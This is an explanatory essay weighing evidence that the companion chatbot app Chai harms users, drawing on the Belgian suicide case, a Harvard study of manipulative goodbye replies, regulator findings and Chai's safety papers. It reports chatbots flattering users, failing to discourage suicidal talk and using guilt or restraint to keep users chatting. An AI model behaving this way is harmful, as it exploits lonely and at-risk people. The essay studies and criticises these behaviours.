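Character.AI, a company in the same business, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Google had already hired away its founders and licensed its technology, according to McKim's *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer, and Character.AI is doing the latter. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

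In one bankruptcy filing, Character.AI blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Families had sued the company over harm to their children, including suicides. But the company also told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal trouble (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

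Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026). Its revenue in August, after months of growth, was $5.3 million, which was less than its average monthly computing bill. It spent another $19.7 million on salaries over the eight months and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

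Chai's position looked much better in 2024, when computing took less than half of its revenue. It has about 15 employees and was already charging users in 2022, whereas Character.AI introduced adverts only in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Character.AI's August revenue works out to about $64 million a year. Chai was reporting far more than that by then, even though Beauchamp had put Character.AI's daily users at 5 million in early 2025, more than three times Chai's. If Chai's figures are accurate, Koebler's headline is too sweeping. But Chai's 2026 releases give its revenue without its costs, and Character.AI also turned to more adverts and tighter limits before it ran out of money.

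## Is there good evidence that this model harms users?

Critics say that Chai's way of making money puts vulnerable people at risk. Pieced together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A company that chooses replies for keeping people talking will end up with bots that flatter users and try to stop them leaving.
2. Lonely and suicidal people are the easiest to keep talking.
3. Romantic bots that users design for themselves deepen the attachment.
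4. The app's checks on age, and on users in crisis, are too weak to protect the people most at risk.

All of these claims are plausible, but only the one about weak checks has good evidence. It also doesn't depend on the others, because an app that mishandles suicidal users is dangerous however its maker trained the model.

### A death in Belgium

Most discussions of harm on Chai begin with the death of a Belgian man in his thirties, which La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* reported in March 2023. Pierre, as the newspaper called him, was a health researcher with a wife and two young children. He had grown more anxious about climate change over about two years. He withdrew from his family, became very religious, and came to believe that only technology could save the planet. He then talked to Eliza, Chai's default bot, morning and evening for six weeks before he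 died by suicide.

His widow gave the newspaper his conversations with the chatbot, Eliza. Its messages almost never contradicted him and included promises to stay with him "forever". When he began to talk about sacrificing himself so that AI would save humanity, Eliza did nothing to stop him. His widow is convinced that he would be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who had seen him occasionally thought so too.

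Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the death "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. Chai responded by showing a message under the chat when a conversation turned to unsafe topics. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, tried the app and still got dangerous answers about suicide "with very little prompting".

The widow may well be right, but this case can't establish that she is. A year earlier, before Pierre had heard of Eliza, he was in enough trouble that she urged him to go to an emergency department. The worldwide suicide rate is also about nine per 100,000 people a year, so among a million users, about 90 would die by suicide each year even if Chai had no effect. This death and the lack of other famous cases are therefore both weak evidence about whether the app raises the risk.

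It is also unclear whether engagement training had anything to do with Pierre's case. His conversations probably took place in early 2023, at about the time Chai published its work on reward models. Some users in Chai's tests had a version without a reward model, and it isn't publicly known which version Pierre used. Eliza had already sent Sheila Heti messages in 2022 demanding that she worship it. A model trained on novels can produce a devoted, mystical companion without being rewarded for keeping people talking, because it only has to continue the story the user has begun.

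Chai would still be responsible if the problem was a model that goes along with whatever text it is given. Its own developers made Eliza and fine-tuned the model behind it, so the company can't blame a user for the character. But switching off the reward model wouldn't have fixed that problem.

In August 2023 the Safe AI Companion Collective complained about Chai to Belgium's data protection authority and its economy ministry. One member was Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert whom the widow's father had contacted. The group objected to weak age checks, a lack of transparency and unclear handling of personal data. Belgian authorities opened an investigation in July 2024, after a complaint from the lawyer Pierre Dewitte. The investigation doesn't seem to have produced a public ruling. A ruling against Chai on the collective's grounds wouldn't establish whether long conversations harm users.

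Lawsuits against Character.AI haven't resolved the question either. The company settled five cases over teenage suicides in January 2026, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026), so those claims never reached a verdict.

### Saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), researchers at Harvard Business School tested whether companion bots try to keep users from leaving. They had GPT-4o play a user on six apps, exchanging four messages with a bot and then saying something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and judged whether the bot's final reply was emotionally manipulative. The six tactics they counted included guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and replies that ignored the goodbye.

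| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Chai's rate is about a third of that, the lowest of the five apps included. Chai's sample had only 200 goodbyes, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 19%, but it is probably below Character.AI's.

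Chai has said openly since 2023 that it trains for longer conversations, yet its bots were less clingy than its rivals'. Its rivals may train even harder for engagement without saying so publicly. The researchers also used an automated connection to Chai rather than the phone app, so the replies they received may not have gone through the same selection as those ordinary users see. Still, the result weakens the critics' case for a simple link between Chai's training and clingy bots.

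The replies counted as manipulative also vary widely. The most common tactic, about a third of the total, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A remark like "You're leaving already?" can be friendly. Another 13% involved physical or coercive restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm, which is harder to defend outside a role-play that the user has chosen.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a bot the researchers had built, and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports this as engagement rising "up to 14×", but the average increase in time was 82 seconds.

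More worryingly, the manipulative replies kept people chatting by provoking curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment explained the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations where people wrote back after such a reply, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one person offered to come back after eight in the evening.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated the app behind it. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people in the chat longest, did no worse than a neutral goodbye.

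Chai's 30-day tests should catch a bot so needy that it drives people away, but not one whose hooks keep them talking. The invented reply that scored highest for Ines the lighthouse keeper, "Before you go, who told you I was here?", is such a hook.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies do psychological harm, and whether they come from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. They also found that only 12% to 23% of conversations on three other chatbots contained a goodbye, so the study covers a small part of how an app might keep someone using it.

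### Lonely users and romantic bots

Lonely people probably use companion apps more than others. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes two men who built a chatbot for entertainment, noticed that many of its users were suffering, and shut it down. Some users were close to homelessness, others wrote about harming themselves, and a small group chatted incessantly.

The distressed users weren't necessarily the ones who used the app constantly, though. Even if Chai's heaviest users were also its loneliest, that wouldn't show that the app had made them lonely, since people may download it because they are already lonely.

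Chai's training method gives some reason to worry anyway. Each reply a user reads can become a training example, so someone who reads 200 replies in a night supplies 20 times as many examples as someone who reads ten. Unless Chai corrects for this, its reward model learns mostly from heavy users, regardless of who they are or why they keep chatting.

People do become attached to companion bots. About half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to earlier research by De Freitas described in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported something like grief. But neither finding compares user-made bots with company-made ones, and Pierre became attached to a default bot. Chai's bot-making tools do clearly increase the supply of romantic bots.

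*AI Companions*, a Stanford report by Linthicum (2026), says companion technology is moving faster than the research on it. Research on whether Chai's user-made bots deepen attachment has barely started.

### Age checks and crisis support

The evidence of weak safeguards is much better, because it comes largely from Chai. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four AI companion companies, including Chai, asking how they had protected children between July and September. Their answers appear in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026.

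When Chai's systems detected self-harm in a user's message, the app did not direct the user to support. When they flagged a message as inappropriate, Chai switched to a model trained to tell the user so. Someone who wrote about hurting themselves could therefore be reprimanded without being given a helpline number. This was more than two years after Chai had added its text about unsafe topics in response to Pierre's death. By then, either Chai had removed that text or the text did not direct users to help.

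Chai, which lets users switch on adult content, also took no action against users below its own minimum age. Like the other three companies, it relied on app store ratings or self-reported ages. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 1% had used Chai, which would be about 25,000 children nationwide.

Chai also didn't check the output of all its models for harmful material. It didn't warn users who tried to generate child sexual abuse material that they might be committing a crime, and it didn't tell eSafety that it reported such material to the authorities. It counted 6.5 people as responsible for safety, a large share of a company of about 15. But that figure includes contractors, and engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on safety.

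Over the three months, Chai, which has more than a million daily users, confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide, against 642 at Character.AI. The low count is weak evidence of safety because a report requires someone to object to a conversation. Pierre's widow said that Eliza had become his confidante, so he was unlikely to report their conversations.

Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, made a companion on Chai and told it he was tired of living. He wrote in September 2024 that it had encouraged him.

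Chai told eSafety that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour before release and regularly afterwards, and that it hides characters its software judges unsuitable for children. It has since reported better complaint tools and a system that redirects conversations about self-harm. It has ended free access in Australia, though requiring a subscription doesn't verify a user's age.

The regulator's findings on Chai are about missing safeguards. It didn't measure what happened to users, so we can't tell from its report how many people were harmed. In a statement from eSafety, commissioner Julie Inman Grant accused companion apps of "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds", which may be true, but her office's findings on Chai don't establish it.

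### Laws that apply to Chai

Most of Australia's binding Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect on 9 March 2026. According to eSafety, they require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, and either to check users' ages or to stop producing material unsuitable for children. A company that defies a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

Two US senators wrote to Chai in April 2025 to ask how it trained its models, and in August 44 state attorneys general wrote to warn Chai and ten other companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. New York's law on AI companions took effect that November and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. Chai fits any ordinary definition of a companion chatbot, including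 Rijo's in *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026). In mid-2025 Chai detected self-harm but referred nobody to crisis services, which would probably break both laws today.

A company could satisfy these crisis rules and still choose every reply to keep adults typing. The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues think the goodbye tactics fit the Act's description of manipulation. Perhaps they do, but a regulator would also have to show actual or likely significant harm, and 82 extra seconds with a chatbot doesn't clearly qualify.

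### Chai's defence

Chai's published defence is partly technical. In the company's 2023 safety framework, Lu and colleagues describe a system that fed thousands of logged conversations to each new bot and ran its replies through an automatic safety classifier. If the classifier flagged too many replies as unsafe, Chai discarded the bot. This is a sensible way to catch a bot that is nasty from the start, but it is less likely to catch one that becomes dangerous over six weeks with a particular person.

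The framework then measures the safety of the whole platform with a single number:

> unsafe share = (words on a list of unsafe words) / (all words in that day's conversations)

The list covers hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. Chai reported that the share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and concluded that its model was safe to deploy.

Checking messages against a list of unsafe words is a bad measure of the risk that critics care about most. Eliza wrote to Pierre, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." That message probably contains no listed words, so it would score as clean. A bot that asked him plainly whether he was thinking about suicide, as a crisis counsellor would, might well make the score worse. Two of the three improvements also probably came before he started talking to Eliza.

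Chai has also argued that safety is good for business. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) gave each new user one of five versions of a model and counted how many came back after 30 days. They scored each version's safety as the average probability, according to an automatic classifier, that a reply was not toxic.

| Version | Safety score | Day-30 retention against the first version |
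|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | baseline |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All users' edits, with a filter on unsafe replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Removing users' unsafe edits to the bots' replies from the training data produced a safer model, but fewer people came back to it. Training on all the edits and then filtering the model's replies did best. So some moderation can raise retention, and Chai doesn't always have to choose between safety and engagement.

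The evidence isn't strong, though. The paper gives neither group sizes nor margins of error, and in one place it gives the average length of a reply as "X". Chai's other 2023 retention tests had margins of about 4.5 percentage points, so seven-point gaps like these could be partly due to chance. More importantly, the paper lists hate, sex and violence as the categories for filtering the training data, but not self-harm. People may well prefer a bot that insults them less, but the study didn't test whether they would come back more often to one that interrupted a suicidal conversation with a helpline number.

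Beauchamp defends Chai by arguing that companionship does people good. He told Latent Space that too much Instagram leaves people feeling sad and lonely, whereas with an AI "you feel like you actually have a friend". He also says that users with depression and eating disorders credit Chai with helping them. Some of them are probably right. But their accounts, like the widow's, rest on a sincere belief about what would have happened without the app, so anyone who discounts hers for that reason has to discount theirs too.

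Research on other chatbots gives Beauchamp better support. De Freitas and colleagues, who criticize how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. That work included a study in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, whereas Beauchamp says a typical session on Chai lasts 90 minutes, and some of its users have used the app for years.
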